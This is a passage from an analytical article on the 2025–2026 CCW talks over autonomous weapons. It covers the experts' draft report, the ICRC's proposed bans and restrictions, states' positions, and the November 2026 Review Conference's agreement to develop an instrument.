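The Martens clause probably survived in the draft. The chair did not mention its removal when he listed the main changes on 3 September, and Human Rights Watch did not include it among the losses. Keeping it would have made little difference to the sceptical states, because it already binds them as customary law and they can go on reading it as a reminder that customary law still applies.

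Accounts differ on how the report treats human rights law. Human Rights Watch says the report narrows the scope from all international law to humanitarian law alone. The chair told the United Nations preparatory meeting a week later that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The United States had suggested similar wording on 1 September. Norway's delegate said then that this wording would include human rights law to the extent that it applies in war, while Israel, which wanted humanitarian law alone, said it could consider the wording. It was acceptable to both because it doesn't settle whether human rights law applies in war, on which they disagree.

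Nobody found a similar compromise for ethics. Panama's delegate told the preparatory meeting that she regretted its deletion, and Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Israel's objection shows that at least one government wanted the commander's duties confined to the law. But the deletion doesn't mean that states jointly rejected ethical considerations, because when every state can block a text, it contains only what the least willing government will accept.

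Even the weakened report worried some governments. Shortly before its adoption, in another session that the United Nations transcribed, Türkiye's delegate said that references to control and human judgement set no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law. She added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

### What the Red Cross asks for

Both sides sometimes cite the ICRC, because it promotes humanitarian law and also wants states to go beyond it. The ICRC's October 2025 position paper analyses humanitarian law's rules on weapons and attacks, but that analysis does not cover ethical concerns, the Martens clause or the limits that come from human rights law.

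This omission gives little support to the exhaustiveness claim, because a paper can leave out a subject without denying that it matters, and the ICRC wants states to address the ethical concerns as well as the legal ones. It doesn't help critics of the claim much either, because the ICRC refers to the Martens clause by its articles in the Geneva Conventions and so clearly doesn't regard the clause as outside humanitarian law.

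In August 2026 the ICRC was more specific about what it wants. In the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it supported the experts' draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for prohibitions and restrictions that would be "additional and complementary to existing IHL". It proposed two insertions:

- A ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers, or whose target profile represents people.
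- A restriction of all other autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.

The munition at the crossing could still use its target profile for armoured vehicles. It could not be used against the bridge, which is only sometimes a military objective, or against the utility trucks, which look like the families' trucks. The small munition above the sleeping scout would be illegal.

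These rules would go beyond existing law, but most of the ICRC's reasons for them come from that law. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a weapon that targets people would not pose a significant risk of hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature has a similar purpose. A bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying commuters by the afternoon, whereas a tank remains a military objective. Both rules would ban some lawful uses in order to protect people whom the law already protects. The ICRC's other reasons include the fear that armed groups would acquire weapons that target people, and that police would use them, which human rights law would probably forbid.

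A state could therefore accept both insertions and still believe the exhaustiveness claim, because a treaty can add rules without adding to the reasons behind them. The insertions would also not protect the men repairing their tank, because a tank is a military objective by nature and the munition's profile describes only the vehicle, not the people beside it. Even the ICRC's proposals, among the stricter ones before the expert group, would let the munition strike immediately.

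### The conference of November 2026

Pressure for a treaty had grown by the time the convention's members met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaigners, counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate. In early September, Human Rights Watch put the number at 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

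The convention takes decisions by consensus, so a majority wasn't enough. Mother Jones reports that the United States, Israel and Russia opposed binding rules. In September Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for any additional restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could considerably reduce the harm of war. American delegates wanted experts to spend more time on how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons and on what measures would help armies comply, which suggests that they saw more need to clarify the law than to add to it.

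These governments could take such positions without believing the exhaustiveness claim. A government might think that soldiers should sometimes show mercy and still not want a treaty about it, perhaps because it doubts its rivals would comply or wants to preserve its own freedom to act. Israel came closest to the claim, because it wanted the text to require compliance with humanitarian law and nothing else. But its position concerned only which legal duties the text should list, which leaves open whether a commander has moral reasons to hold fire.

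Austria had already answered the view that states should leave humanitarian law alone. In June 2025, it said that states are allowed to add to that law and that doing so is their job, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. English-language reports also give the word as "elaborate". The expert group has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that this fell short of repeated appeals from the UN and humanitarian organizations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called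 it a significant achievement, but said that a binding instrument was still possible.

The conference's president described the task ahead as working out which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate. If the experts keep to that description, ethical objections will have to be made as arguments for new rules of humanitarian law, as the objection to blinding was. States that lose patience could write a treaty outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. No single government could block that treaty, but it would not bind the states that stayed out. Until there are new rules or a treaty, whether the munition waits for the tank crew will depend on the policy of the government that owns it and on the officers who write its orders.
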